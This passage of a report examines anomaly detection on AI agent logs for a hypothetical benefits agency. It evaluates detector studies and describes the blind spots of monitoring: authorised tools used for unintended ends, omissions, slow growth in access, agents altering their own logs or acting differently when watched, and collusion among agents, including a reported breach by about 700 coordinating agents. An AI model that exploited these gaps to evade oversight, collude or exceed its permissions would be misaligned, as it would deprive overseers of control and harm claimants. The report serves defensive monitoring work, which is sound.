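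The table shows how often each event followed another in six invented sessions of the benefits agency's agent. All six are normal, and they are short to keep the arithmetic simple. In two of them, the agent follows the usual route: read_letter, open_record, search_guidance, draft_reply, send_to_officer. In another, it searches the guidance twice. In one it searches before it opens the record, and in one it skips the guidance. In the last, it follows the usual route, except that it tries to update an address before drafting the reply and is refused.

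| Previous event | open_record | search_guidance | update_address, refused | draft_reply | send_to_officer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| read_letter | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| open_record | 0 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| search_guidance | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| update_address, refused | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| draft_reply | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

A count of zero would give an event a probability of zero, even if it could still happen. The usual remedy is to add a small amount to every count, here 0.1. There are seven possible next events: the six that occur in these sessions and a catch-all for anything new, so each total rises by 0.7. After read_letter, the probability of open_record is (5 + 0.1) / (6 + 0.7) = 0.76.

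The score of a session is the sum of −ln(p) over its transitions, where p is the probability of each event given the one before. An expected event adds almost nothing, and the amount grows as p falls. A session on the usual route scores 0.27 + 0.49 + 0.77 + 0.09, or about 1.6.

In the next session, the permission system denies the agent's request three times, and the agent then calls search_shared_folder, a tool it has never used before.

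| Transition | Probability | −ln(p) |
|---|---|---|
| read_letter → open_record | 0.76 | 0.27 |
| open_record → search_guidance | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| search_guidance → update_address, refused | 0.16 | 1.81 |
| refused → refused again | 0.06 | 2.83 |
| refused → refused again | 0.06 | 2.83 |
| refused → search_shared_folder | 0.06 | 2.83 |
| search_shared_folder → draft_reply | 0.14 | 1.95 |
| draft_reply → send_to_officer | 0.91 | 0.09 |
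| Total | | 13.1 |

The first refusal adds only 1.81, because a refusal occurred once in training. Most of the total comes from the repeats and the new tool. The table has no data on transitions out of search_shared_folder, so it assigns equal probability to each of the seven possibilities.

Summing gives long sessions high scores even when they are ordinary. An ordinary session of 50 steps, at the same average of 0.41 per transition, would score about 20, more than the suspicious one. Dividing by length can hide a few unusual transitions in a long session. If the eight transitions above were part of an otherwise ordinary session of 50 steps, the average would only rise from 0.41 to 0.61. A reasonable compromise is to take the highest total over any four consecutive transitions, which is 10.4 for the suspicious session and 1.6 for the normal one.

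Next-event prediction is good at finding collective anomalies like this one, where order and repetition matter more than any single event. It is weak at finding anomalies in the details that parsing removes. When Du and colleagues also tested DeepLog on network security logs containing six suspicious activities, it found five but missed the first appearance of an undocumented computer's address. The benefits agency would have the same problem with claimant numbers, because opening the wrong person's record produces the same event, open_record, as opening the right one, so the score would not change.

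### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild the original from them. Engineers train it on normal sessions. Because the compressed form has so little room, the network has to rely on regularities in the data, and it rebuilds badly when a session breaks them. The anomaly score is the average squared difference between the original values x and the rebuilt values x̂:

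error = (1/n) × Σ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

For example, if in every normal session the agent drafts one reply for each record it opens, the network can store both counts as one number. It reconstructs a session with four records and four replies exactly, so the error is 0. It might reconstruct a session with four records and no replies as two records and two replies, giving an error of (2² + 2²) / 2 = 4.

*Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) adapts the method to AI agents. The model takes an embedding of each step in order, compresses the trajectory into 128 numbers, and rebuilds the steps from them. Advani had earlier tried averaging the embeddings, but this worked poorly because an average dilutes an unusual step. In a trajectory of 50 steps, one unusual step moves the average by only a fiftieth of its difference from a normal step.

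Trajectory Guard also learns to detect whether a trajectory fits its task. Training minimises the sum of the contrastive loss and half the reconstruction loss. The contrastive loss is low when a task and its own trajectory have similar numerical representations and the trajectories of other tasks have less similar ones. This allows the model to find contextual anomalies. One of Advani's examples is a command to close a music app, which is sensible in general but not in the middle of a search for songs.

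A fixed 128 numbers may not be enough to represent a long trajectory, and Advani found that accuracy fell on trajectories with more than ten steps. The benefits agency would probably have to divide its 50-step sessions into stages. An autoencoder with too much capacity, however, may rebuild strange sessions as accurately as normal ones and give both a low score.

### What changes when a language model chooses the steps

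DeepLog assumes that a program with fixed logic wrote the log. Such a program's source code contains a limited number of logging statements, which limits the number of event types. An agent's software also uses fixed names for its tools, but much of what matters is in free text, such as search terms, retrieved documents and the model's messages. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 90 studies, therefore describes agent logs as semi-structured.

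If the agency drops the free text, a search for "change of address" and a search for "export all claimants" become the same event. Keeping all of the text makes nearly every event unique, so the baseline contains nothing comparable. A compromise is to group calls by what they do, such as reading one record, reading many records, writing, or contacting an outside system, and to use embeddings for the text. Wang and colleagues also caution that records in the same format may differ in meaning. "Success" from a database may mean that a record changed, while "success" from an email tool may only mean that a server accepted the message.

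Agents also take different routes to the same goal. In the worked example, the harmless session that searched the guidance before opening the record scores 4.9, three times as much as the usual route, even though it was in the training data. If many harmless sessions score this high, a moderately suspicious one will not stand out.

Du and colleagues' tests with virtual machines show how much a method can depend on regular behaviour. When each machine was stopped and restarted a random number of times, a method that looks for fixed relations between event counts flagged almost every machine, and only 2 per cent of its alarms were correct. When every machine followed the same short pattern, 83 per cent of its alarms were correct. DeepLog did well in both tests, although even the random sequences came from a script with a handful of commands.

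One remedy is to learn only which steps must come before others. Wang and colleagues describe a method that infers these constraints by comparing repeated trajectories and leaves the remaining order free. At the benefits agency, draft_reply must come before send_to_officer, but open_record and search_guidance could come in either order without raising the anomaly score.

Long sequences rarely repeat. Even six event types can form more than 60 million different sequences of ten events. The agency's 20,000 daily sessions contain about 800,000 sequences of that length, so a table of counts would have no data for most of the possible ones. Short histories, broader event types and neural networks all reduce the problem, but each treats some different behaviours as the same.

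### Keeping the baseline up to date

Drift is a change in behaviour that makes an old baseline wrong. A new version of the language model can cause it overnight. For instance, the new version might check the guidance twice as often, which would trigger false alarms and make a real incident hard to find among them.

Many event types in the Blue Gene/L log appeared only during certain periods. When Du and colleagues trained DeepLog on the first 1 per cent of the normal entries and never updated it, 40.1 per cent of harmless entries raised an alarm. Ten times as much training data only reduced this to 38.2 per cent, because the older entries still lacked the new patterns that appeared later. When they simulated a user who reported every false alarm, and DeepLog updated itself after each report, the rate fell to 1.7 per cent with the smaller training set and 1.1 per cent with the larger one.

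That simulated user never made a mistake, but a tired officer might dismiss the suspicious session from the worked example as a false alarm. If the software then adds that session to the table, the session's score drops from 13.1 to 5.5, just above the 5.3 that the harmless session that searched the guidance first now scores. The drop is large partly because the table is tiny. But even a large baseline has few examples of what normally follows a refusal, so a few wrong labels there could badly distort the scores.

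The agency could avoid some of this work by running a new model on copies of old letters before release, with its tools connected to a test database. The results would provide a first baseline for the new version, which the agency should compare with the old baseline. If the new model makes twice as many forbidden requests, adopting the new baseline would stop the alarms even though the requests are still unacceptable. Changes in log wording have to be handled separately. *LogRouter* (2026) mentions LogRobust, a method that represents log messages by meaning so that a reworded message doesn't automatically look new.

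A detector can adapt to gradual drift by updating its expected level a little with each observation. Shukla uses a moving average, θ(t) = λS(t) + (1 − λ)θ(t − 1), where S(t) is the latest score, θ is the expected level, and λ is the weight of new data, by default 0.25. If the score jumps and stays high, only about 6 per cent of the gap between the score and the expected level remains after ten observations, and the detector treats the new level as normal. This suits harmless change, but the detector could also come to treat the slow growth in an agent's access, described in the previous section, as normal. It is safer to keep a fixed baseline as well, say from January, and have someone compare it with current behaviour every month.

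Demand for public services also varies by season. When benefit rates change each year, the agency might receive 35,000 letters a day instead of 20,000, with far more questions about payments. Measures such as refused calls per session should be more stable than daily totals, although the mix of letters will still change. Shukla recommends a window long enough to cover a typical cycle. An annual cycle would require at least a year of logs, and few agencies will run the same model unchanged for that long. The agency may have to accept more alarms in its first busy season, or test the agent beforehand on letters from the previous year.

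Training data can contain bad behaviour. If the agent has always opened neighbours' records unnecessarily, the baseline will include this as normal. *Log-based Anomaly Detection with Deep Learning* divided Spirit, another supercomputer log, into blocks of 100 lines and found anomalies in 48.5 per cent of the earlier blocks, which served as training data, but in only 3.5 per cent of the later ones. A model trained on the earlier blocks as if they were clean would have learned to treat many anomalies as normal. Isolation forests can tolerate some anomalies in the training data, but DeepLog expects purely normal data. The agency should at least have people read a random sample of training sessions, and remove sessions linked to complaints or known incidents.

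Comparisons are fairer when each task has its own baseline. A letter about a medical reassessment may need six documents, while a change of address needs one record, so a single average would be wrong for both. But splitting the data leaves fewer examples for each task, and a type of letter that arrives three times a week may never get a reliable baseline. For small samples, Shukla suggests shrinkage, which pulls a noisy estimate towards a simpler, more stable one. The software should assign the task category before the agent starts work, because an agent that chose the category itself might misread a letter and have its actions compared with the wrong baseline.

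The first few weeks of logs contain no annual rate change and perhaps no serious fault in another department's register, so a baseline built from them will lack the normal responses to these events. The number of sessions is unlikely to be the main difficulty, since the benefits agency could collect 4,855, as many as DeepLog used for training, in about a quarter of a day. Shukla proposes calibrating the detector during a "quiet period" of normal operation, which is sensible as long as people review that period closely.

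Until then, the agency has to rely more on permissions, fixed rules and tests that need no history. Wang and colleagues describe one such test, which checks for repeated calls with similar content, a sign that the agent is repeating itself without making progress. It could have caught the three refusals in the worked example on the first day, but it would have missed the search of the shared folder, which happened only once.

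## How well detectors work on the records of AI agents

Most of the test results in the last section came from the logs of ordinary software, but five papers from August 2025 to October 2026 test detectors on the records of AI agents. The detectors were fairly good at finding faults that researchers had planted in correct trajectories, and much worse at finding failures that left no error message. None of the papers tests for loss of control, and only two give a false-positive rate.

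### What F1 and AUROC leave out

Four of the five papers report accuracy mainly as an F1 score or a false-positive rate, and the fifth uses AUROC. F1 combines precision, the share of alarms that are real incidents, with sensitivity, the share of incidents that raise an alarm (these papers usually call it recall):

F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity)

Suppose a test set contains 100 anomalous sessions and 100 normal ones, and a detector flags 90 of the anomalous sessions and 10 of the normal ones. Its precision and sensitivity are both 90 per cent, so its F1 is 0.90. A useless detector that flagged all 200 sessions would have an F1 of 0.67, because its sensitivity would be 100 per cent. Its macro-F1, the average of the F1 for anomalies and the F1 for normal sessions, would be only 0.33.

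F1 depends on the mix of sessions in the test. Nearly all of the benefits agency's 20,000 daily sessions would be harmless, so a detector that flags 10 per cent of harmless sessions would raise about 2,000 false alarms a day, despite its F1 of 0.90 in the test. To predict the number of alarms, the agency needs the false-positive rate, which it cannot work out from F1 alone.

AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous session scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is no better than chance. If two anomalous sessions score 13.1 and 4.0 and two normal ones score 1.6 and 4.9, the anomalous session scores higher in three of the four pairs, and AUROC is 0.75.

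Unlike F1, AUROC does not change with the proportion of anomalies, which helps when comparing detectors across datasets. But AUROC summarises performance across all thresholds, including many that nobody would use, while the agency has to choose one. Even a false-positive rate of 5 per cent would mean about 1,000 false alarms a day. Two detectors with the same AUROC can perform very differently at the much lower rates that the agency could handle.

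### Faults planted in correct trajectories

Advani trained Trajectory Guard, the autoencoder described in the last section, on 5,752 correct trajectories. For the main test, Advani had GPT-5 create anomalies by inserting one to three steps that looked plausible but did not belong. For example, GPT-5 added a search for new applications to download to a task about roaming charges and a phone upgrade. The test contained 1,000 correct trajectories and 836 altered ones from two public collections: Galileo, which has plain-language commands from fields such as banking and telecoms, and AgentAlign, which has structured tool calls.

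Trajectory Guard's F1 was 0.88 on Galileo and 0.94 on AgentAlign. Advani gives no false-positive rate, but the precision, sensitivity and size of each test imply about 10 per cent on Galileo and 4 per cent on AgentAlign. Advani also asked four language models to judge the trajectories. The best, Gemini Flash 1.5, had a combined F1 of 0.95, compared with 0.92 for Trajectory Guard, but took 603 milliseconds per trajectory, while Trajectory Guard took 32.

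An isolation forest scored 0.53 and a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around normal data, scored 0.55. Both did worse than flagging every trajectory, which would have scored about 0.63. Both methods used the averaged embeddings that Advani later abandoned, so these results don't show how well the methods would do with better inputs, such as counts of tool calls.

The test has two weaknesses. Inserting steps usually makes a trajectory longer, and Advani did not check how many anomalies counting steps alone would have found. Advani also chose the threshold that gave the highest F1 on a validation set in which half the trajectories were anomalous. Such a set is a poor guide to the right threshold for a service where incidents are rare.

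Advani also tested Trajectory Guard on two outside collections. It flagged 86 per cent of 3,802 trajectories from RAS-Eval, a security benchmark, and 92 per cent of 184 failure logs from Who&When, a collection of records from systems with several agents. These tests are more realistic because Advani did not create the faults. But neither collection included normal trajectories, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100 per cent. Two of the language models did score 100 per cent on Who&When, which may mean that they detect failures very well or that they flag too many trajectories.

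Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TrajAD*, planted faults on a larger scale. Their dataset, TrajBench, starts from correct trajectories in five fields, including mathematics, programming and web navigation. They introduced an error into one step of each trajectory and had a language model write the remaining steps as if the error had happened. This is more realistic than inserting a stray step into an otherwise correct trajectory, because real errors affect later steps.

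TrajBench has 63,484 trajectories. Half are anomalous, split roughly equally among three types. In task failures, the agent reasons badly or calls the wrong tool. In inefficient trajectories, it finishes the task but takes unnecessary steps or repeats itself. In unwarranted continuations, it carries on although the task is impossible or already complete. People who reviewed 500 trajectories agreed with the assigned type in 96.2 per cent of cases.

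The detector, also called TrajAD, is a small language model with 4 billion parameters that Liu and colleagues trained further on TrajBench. It reached a macro-F1 of 81.8 per cent, compared with 70.4 per cent for the same model without the extra training. The largest of the other models compared had only 8 billion parameters, so the result does not show whether a leading model would need the extra training. Liu and colleagues do not publish a false-positive rate, but it would be about 17 per cent if the errors fell equally on normal and anomalous trajectories.

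They also trained a version on four of the five fields and tested it on the fifth, in which agents act in a physical or simulated environment. Its macro-F1 was 83.1 per cent, compared with 83.8 per cent for a version trained on all five. This is encouraging for an agency with few incidents of its own to learn from. But the same procedure produced the faults in every field, so the detector may partly have learned to recognise that procedure.

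TrajAD also has to identify the first wrong step, which would save an investigator time. In preliminary experiments, models could score around 71.5 per cent when they only had to give the step's number, but they often got it right without finding the actual fault. Liu and colleagues therefore also required a roughly matching description of the error. TrajAD met both requirements in 53.8 per cent of cases, while none of the untrained models reached 10 per cent.

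### Simulated work and a real assistant

Adaptive Multi-Dimensional Monitoring, the detector from the last section, combines moving averages with the Mahalanobis distance. Shukla tested it on simulated agents that modernised software, checked data quality and drafted credit-risk memos. The simulation included four types of anomaly: goal drift (agents departing from their specification), safety violations such as toxic responses, sudden negative feedback from users, and sudden increases in tool use. Shukla mainly compared the detector with fixed limits for each measurement, moving averages alone and the Mahalanobis distance alone.

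For goal drift, the false-positive rate was 0.9 per cent, compared with 4.5 per cent for fixed limits. Shukla does not give the sensitivity at that setting. Catching 95 per cent of anomalies across all four types meant a false-positive rate of 7.5 per cent, compared with 18.6 per cent for fixed limits. It would therefore be wrong to quote the 0.9 per cent and the 95 per cent as if one setting had achieved both.

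These results support combining measurements instead of setting a separate limit for each, at least in this simulation. How well they carry over to real agents depends on whether real goal drift changes the measurements the way Shukla's program assumed.

Shukla also collected 8,400 events over two weeks from an assistant that office staff were already using. Two people independently labelled the anomalies, with high agreement (a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). Shukla publishes no separate scores for these events and does not say how many were anomalous, so what could have been the most relevant test in the five papers provides no evidence of the detector's accuracy in real use.

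The speed figures also need checking. In the text, the detector is 2.3 to 3.9 seconds faster than fixed limits across the anomaly types, but in the results table it is 6.7 seconds faster for goal drift.

### Failures that nobody planted

Pathak, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories*, waited for agents to fail on their own. They ran two assistants, each made up of several agents: one answered questions about the stock market, and the other did research and writing. They varied the users' requests, the underlying models and the standing instructions, some of which they made deliberately vague. A trajectory counted as anomalous if it left the path that an expert expected, used any agent or tool more than once, or contained an error. By this standard, 62 per cent of the stock-market trajectories and 64 per cent of the research and writing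 ones were anomalous. (The paper gives a total of 4,275 stock-market trajectories, but its counts of normal and anomalous ones add up to 4,725.)

The detectors used 16 measurements, such as the number of tool calls and the total number of steps. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, was trained on labelled examples of both normal and anomalous trajectories. Support vector data description (SVDD) fitted a boundary around normal trajectories only, which is closer to the benefits agency's situation. The false-positive rates below are calculated from the published scores.

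| Detector | Test | Sensitivity | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | Stock market | 97% | 0.4% |
| XGBoost | Research and writing | 99% | 12% |
| SVDD | Stock market | 96% | 3% |
| SVDD | Research and writing | 98% | 24% |
| Isolation forest | Stock market | 97% | 23% |
| Isolation forest | Research and writing | 92% | 16% |

SVDD's false-positive rate was about eight times as high on the research and writing assistant as on the stock-market one. That test had only about 49 normal trajectories, so the exact figure is uncertain. Even so, an agency can't assume that a detector will have the same false-positive rate on its system as it had on another.

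The definition of an anomaly also made the test easier. Half of the anomalous stock-market trajectories used an agent or tool more than once, and repetition raises the counts that the detectors received as input. The same definition would label the benefits agency's harmless session as anomalous because it searched the guidance twice. XGBoost missed 13 anomalies in the stock-market test, and SVDD also missed all 13. Pathak and colleagues found that the missed cases tended to be short trajectories that took a wrong path without repetition or errors. Their results support using simple counts to find loops and errors, but give much less reason to rely on counts to find mistakes that involve neither.

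Naagarajan and Streif (2026) examined how much a detector adds beyond simple facts such as the length of a trajectory in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*. In their benchmark, SILENT-Bench, agents served simulated customers of an airline and a shop. A program judged success from the final state of the database, so an agent could not pass by ending with a confident message. The main test used a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, which failed in 596 of 660 runs. In most failures, the agent stopped early or handed the customer to a human without doing the work.

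| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Internal states of the agent's model | 0.787 |
| Number of steps | 0.716 |
| Repeated tool calls and repeated text | 0.670 |
| Length of the transcript | 0.640 |
| Transitions between tools that successful runs did not contain | 0.619 |
| Embedding of the agent's text | 0.551 |
| Another language model's judgement | 0.433 |

Counting steps worked better than using any other signal in the table except the internal states, which are the numbers inside the neural network just before the agent acts. The benefits agency cannot see these numbers because an outside company runs its model, so its best option in the table would be to count steps.

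A detector based on transcript length would need separate calibration for each task. Failing runs had longer transcripts than successful ones in the airline test (AUROC 0.740 for transcript length) but slightly shorter ones in the shop test (0.456). At the benefits agency, the relationship between length and failure could also differ between a change of address and a medical reassessment.

Only one language model was tested as a reviewer, with one fixed prompt. It judged 99 per cent of runs to be failures, and ranking runs by its confidence was no better than chance. The task was hard partly because a successful run could end with the same polite hand-off as a failed one, and the model could not inspect the database. A stronger model with access to the database might do much better.

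The text embedding's performance depended heavily on which language model played the customer. Its AUROC was 0.805 with GPT-4o and 0.547 with a different model, with the agent's settings unchanged. Members of the public write very differently from either model, so a public body should be wary of a text-based detector tested only on simulated users.

The hardest failures to detect were those without tool errors, for which the internal states had an AUROC of 0.624 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.523 to 0.720), only somewhat better than chance. In a smaller collection of 165 runs, a combination of internal states, text and tool errors found 63 per cent of all failures at a false-positive rate of 10 per cent, and 58 per cent at a rate of 5 per cent. Naagarajan and Streif conclude that such a detector should rank runs for human review and not replace it.

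### What the scores mean for an agency

The next table converts the results into false alarms per 20,000 harmless sessions. The false-positive rates for Advani, Liu and Pathak are the estimates given above. Shukla's rate applies to points in a stream of measurements, so using it for whole sessions is only a rough comparison.

| Test | Anomalies found | False-positive rate | False alarms per 20,000 harmless sessions |
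|---|---|---|---|
| Advani, Trajectory Guard | 86–93% | 4–10% | 800–2,000 |
| Liu and colleagues, TrajAD | about 82% | about 17% | about 3,400 |
| Shukla, all anomaly types | 95% | 7.5% | 1,500 |
| Pathak and colleagues, SVDD | 96–98% | 3–24% | 600–4,800 |
| Naagarajan and Streif, combined signals | 58–63% | 5–10% | 1,000–2,000 |

At five minutes per alarm, checking 1,000 false alarms a day would take more than 80 hours of officers' time. The agency could raise the threshold, but most of the papers do not show how many anomalies their detectors would still find if only one harmless session in a thousand raised an alarm.

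The table also can't be used to rank the detectors, because the tests differ so much in difficulty. Finding an irrelevant step that GPT-5 inserted is probably easier than noticing that an agent politely gave up. The lowest sensitivity in the table comes from the test designed most carefully to exclude easy clues.

### How close the tests come to loss of control

None of the five papers describes a test in which an operator tried and failed to stop an agent. They therefore don't measure the second condition in the Institute for Security and Technology's definition of loss of control, which concerns whether operators can stop the agent or undo the results.

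RAS-Eval comes closest to the first condition, a departure from authorised limits, because it contains agents that failed security tests. Trajectory Guard's result on RAS-Eval suggests that it could detect some hijacked agents, but the collection has no normal trajectories, so the result doesn't show how many false alarms the detector would raise. Shukla's goal drift also resembles the first condition, but it is only a pattern in simulated measurements.

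In some of TrajBench's unwarranted continuations, Liu and colleagues added a signal that the task was complete and had the simulated agent ignore it. This is a little like the benefits agency's agent sending 300 more letters after a stop command. It isn't clear how well TrajAD recognises this behaviour, because a completed task is different from an officer's order and Liu and colleagues break down their main results by field, not by type of anomaly.

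The other anomalies are mostly ordinary failures: loops, wrong tools, missing work and high costs. These matter to an agency that wants its letters answered properly, but an agent could also exceed its permissions while doing its task well. SILENT-Bench defines success by the final state of the database, so a run where the agent read forty unnecessary records and then made the correct booking would count as a success. If such runs were in the baseline, the detector would learn to treat them as normal.

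### Which anomalies researchers have studied

The survey by Wang and colleagues covers 90 studies, nine of them on anomaly detection. Seven of the nine look for safety risks, including two that also look for failed execution, and the other two look only for failed execution. One study looks for behavioural backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make an agent misbehave, and another checks proposed tool calls against the user's request and the history of the session. Only four of the nine methods can give a result while the agent is still working. The list is incomplete, since it includes only one of the five papers discussed above, the one by Pathak and colleagues.

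However, none of the survey's descriptions of the nine studies mentions an agent that ignores or resists an operator's attempt to stop it. Six methods assess a whole run and three can flag part of one, but none assesses a series of runs over several weeks. Detecting a slow increase in an agent's access, like the one in the invented example of the benefits agency's year, would require this. Wang and colleagues also note that some problems arise from exchanges between agents, so assessing each agent separately may miss them.

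The logs may also leave out information that detectors need. According to the survey, existing logging methods can record operations in detail but keep less complete information about permissions. A detector that receives only the tools, times and results of calls may be unable to tell an unusual but permitted lookup from a forbidden one that succeeded.

None of the five papers reports a test on logs from a public body. One TrajAD author works at an information technology centre for China's people's courts, but TrajBench contains no court records. Wang and colleagues list 18 public datasets of agent records, at least five of them from coding agents, and do not describe any as coming from a public service. Government agencies may have run their own tests without publishing them.

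The airline and shop tasks in SILENT-Bench are probably the closest match to the benefits agency's work, since the agents in them also look up a person's record and act on it under a set of rules. But benefit claims can last for years, and many letters enclose evidence or raise several issues. Before relying on a detector, the agency would need to measure its false-positive rate on a few weeks of the agency's own reviewed sessions. It could measure sensitivity by planting faults in copies of old sessions. These could include forbidden lookups and actions after a stop command, which the published tests largely leave out.

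## Why unusual behaviour and dangerous behaviour differ

However carefully the benefits agency measures its detector's error rates, the detector only scores how unusual a session is. In 1987, the computer scientist Dorothy Denning argued that anyone who exploits a weakness in a computer system has to use the system abnormally, so abnormal patterns of use could reveal security violations. Gates and Taylor (2006), in *Challenging the Anomaly Detection Paradigm*, accept that this may have been true of a single computer in 1987, but they object that later researchers also assumed the reverse, that abnormal activity is malicious. Even if every hijacked session is unusual, almost every unusual session might be harmless, such as one in which the agent handles a letter from somebody with complicated circumstances.

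For an AI agent, the argument that a detector will catch loss of control has four premises:

1. Loss of control changes what the agent does.
2. The change leaves a trace in a log.
3. The trace departs from the baseline.
4. The departure scores above the threshold.

The detector catches an incident only when all four premises hold. If each premise held in 90 per cent of the cases that satisfied the ones before it, to use an invented figure, the detector would catch 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent, of incidents. A detector that relies on four fairly safe assumptions can therefore still miss many incidents. Even if all four always held, an alarm would not prove loss of control, because harmless sessions can score just as high.

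### Changes that never reach a log

Loss of control may not make an agent behave unusually, because it depends partly on people and equipment. Suppose a software update on Monday breaks the agency's stop command, and nobody tries the command until Thursday. For three days the agent answers letters exactly as before, so nobody could detect the fault from its behaviour.

The premise barely holds against this objection. Under the Institute for Security and Technology's definition, a broken stop command becomes a loss of control only when the agent also goes outside its authorised limits, which requires it to act differently or fail to act. The agency can also produce the missing evidence by stopping a test session every morning and checking that the tool calls end.

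The second premise depends on what the agency records and whose systems the agent uses. If the agency's agent discusses a claimant's rent arrears with a housing association's agent, the agency's logs would contain their messages but not what the other agent did with the claimant's details. Chetan Arora, a cybersecurity academic at Monash University in Australia, told The Indian Express that good tools do not yet exist for monitoring exchanges between two organisations.

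The agency can still log its own side properly. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends recording and reviewing agents' messages to each other and their outputs, and replacing free-form messages with structured handoffs, such as a form with fixed fields. A form that holds only a case number and an amount owed is easier to check and gives the agents less room for undisclosed arrangements. The agency should not rely only on logs that an agent can edit, because the agent may alter its own records or behave differently when watched.

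### Sessions that look normal

Arora lists the use of an authorised tool for an unintended purpose among the behaviours that current monitoring is likely to miss, which is a problem for the third premise. For example, a man might write to the benefits agency to ask where his former partner now lives. The agent opens her record, searches the guidance, drafts a reply containing her new address and passes the draft to an officer. The agent is authorised to use all of these tools, and it uses them in the most common order. In the earlier table of transitions, the session scores 1.6, the same as a routine change of address, even though it could be the most dangerous session of the day if she moved to get away from him.

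The detector needs more context to distinguish dangerous behaviour from unusual behaviour. The agency lets the agent open records so that it can help the person who wrote in. If the log stores that person's claimant number next to the claimant number on the record the agent opened, a program can look for sessions where the two differ. Some differences will be legitimate, because parents write about their children's claims and solicitors write for clients. The program therefore also needs a list of authorised representatives. The check won't work if the agency leaves claimant numbers out of the log for privacy.

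Omissions, where an agent leaves out work it should have done, are another difficulty for the third premise. Naagarajan and Streif give an example from their airline tests. A customer wanted to change a reservation. The agent reasoned about the request, looked up the customer's details, reasoned again and transferred the conversation to a human without changing anything. The run took four steps, produced no error and ended politely.

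Naagarajan and Streif replayed the 596 failed runs from their main test and found only 66 in which the agent took a step that made the goal unreachable. In the rest, the agent failed by leaving out necessary steps, and an agent that stops early has little opportunity to repeat itself. A detector that looked for repeated tool calls and repeated transitions between tools found any in only 27 per cent of failed runs, compared with 14 per cent of successful ones.

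An omission can matter a great deal in a benefits agency. Suppose the agent must pass every letter that mentions an eviction to a welfare officer the same day. After a model update, it sometimes treats these letters as simple changes of address. It is then making decisions that the agency reserved for people, but the anomaly score of each affected session may fall because the session now resembles those for the most common type of letter.

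Daily totals of letters handed to officers could reveal the change. If about 200 letters a day mention an eviction, and their number varies randomly from day to day, the standard deviation is roughly √200, or 14. A drop from 200 handovers to 120 is then more than five standard deviations. Real totals vary more, because evictions may cluster at the end of the month. If the agent had neglected these letters from the beginning, the baseline would already be too low and the total would not drop. A better check is to have a separate program search incoming letters for mentions of eviction and confirm that each one reached an officer.

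### Departures too small to notice

The fourth premise can fail even when the log contains a real departure from the baseline. Arora describes an agent that over time "ends up doing far more than anyone originally signed off on", without any single moment that looks like an incident. Suppose the average number of records the agent opens per letter grows by 5 per cent a month, from 1.2 in January to about 2.2 a year later. If the detector relearns its baseline every month, the average session scores only about 0.1 against the month before. Against a fixed January baseline, it would score about 1.9 by the end of the year, still far below the threshold of 5.

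The monthly average still nearly doubles over the year. A plot would show the rise, but not whether the agency approved the additional access. To find that out, someone has to compare what the agent does now with a written statement of its purpose, preferably on a fixed date, whether or not there has been an alarm.

Coordination between agents is similarly hard to detect, because each agent's part may be small. Arora gives the example of the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI agents in an evaluation had found a way to communicate with one another, and roughly 700 of them took part in the breach. In Arora's view, no agent looked suspicious individually, and the danger was visible only across the group.

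*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) suggests watching outcomes across agents as well as their messages, much as market regulators watch prices and bids. Suppose the benefits agency has several agents that propose small payments and another that checks them. The checker normally rejects 5 per cent of proposals, but it has approved all of the last 200 from one agent. Each approval looks ordinary on its own, but if that agent's proposals were no better than the others', the probability of 200 approvals in a row would be 0.95²⁰⁰, or less than 1 in 28,000.

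An agent's unusual behaviour may have an innocent explanation, such as that it only handles the simplest payments. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) accounts for this in its test of detectors for collusion, meaning secret cooperation between agents, by including honest groups that look guilty. In some of these groups, agents coordinate honestly over a private channel. In others, agents are told to collude and refuse. A detector that raises an alarm on these groups has probably learned to recognise private channels or suspicious instructions instead of collusion. The result also depends on whether the test counts every attempt at collusion or only the successful ones.

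Reading the messages may not show whether agents are colluding either. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) reports that in one test environment, agents put their coordination into words in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes. The paper's detectors combine readings from inside several agents' neural networks. The benefits agency has no access to such readings, so it would have to rely on outcomes.

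### Rare cases that are harmless

Suppose a widow writes to the benefits agency after moving back from abroad. Her records are under two surnames, she receives a foreign pension, and her son manages her affairs. To answer her letter, the agent opens five records and searches the guidance six times, and the permission system refuses one request. On the number of records alone, the session scores (5 − 1.2) / 0.5 = 7.6, well above the threshold of 5. An officer working through sessions from the highest score down would reach the widow's letter long before the one that disclosed a woman's address to her former partner.

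Ordinary office computing has the same problem. *Malicious Behavior Detection using Windows Audit Logs* (2015) mentions new software, a change of duties and a temporary user as harmless reasons for logs to differ from the baseline. It addresses this by training the detector on examples of malicious software as well as normal activity. This would be harder for the benefits agency, which has no collection of past losses of control and would have to invent examples.

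Whether an unusual action is wrong also depends on local policy. Gates and Taylor point out that a military network might treat file sharing between users' computers as malicious, while a university might consider it normal. An agent may likewise need to open a brother's record for one benefit but have no legitimate reason to do so for another. Arora argues that monitoring is only as good as the boundary it checks against, and that many organisations introduce agents without writing that boundary down. An officer with a score of 7.6 and no written boundary must use personal judgement to decide whether five records were too many.

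Gates and Taylor also note that the field commonly assumes administrators can interpret anomalies. A score is hard to interpret unless the alarm shows the measurements behind it. For example, an officer given only a Mahalanobis distance of 40 would not know where to start, but could begin with the opened records if the alarm showed "five records opened, average 1.2".

These false alarms also affect the same people repeatedly. The widow's next letter will probably be just as complicated. If the agency holds every flagged letter until an officer checks it, people with unusual lives will regularly wait longer for their money.

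### Rules, scores and reviewers

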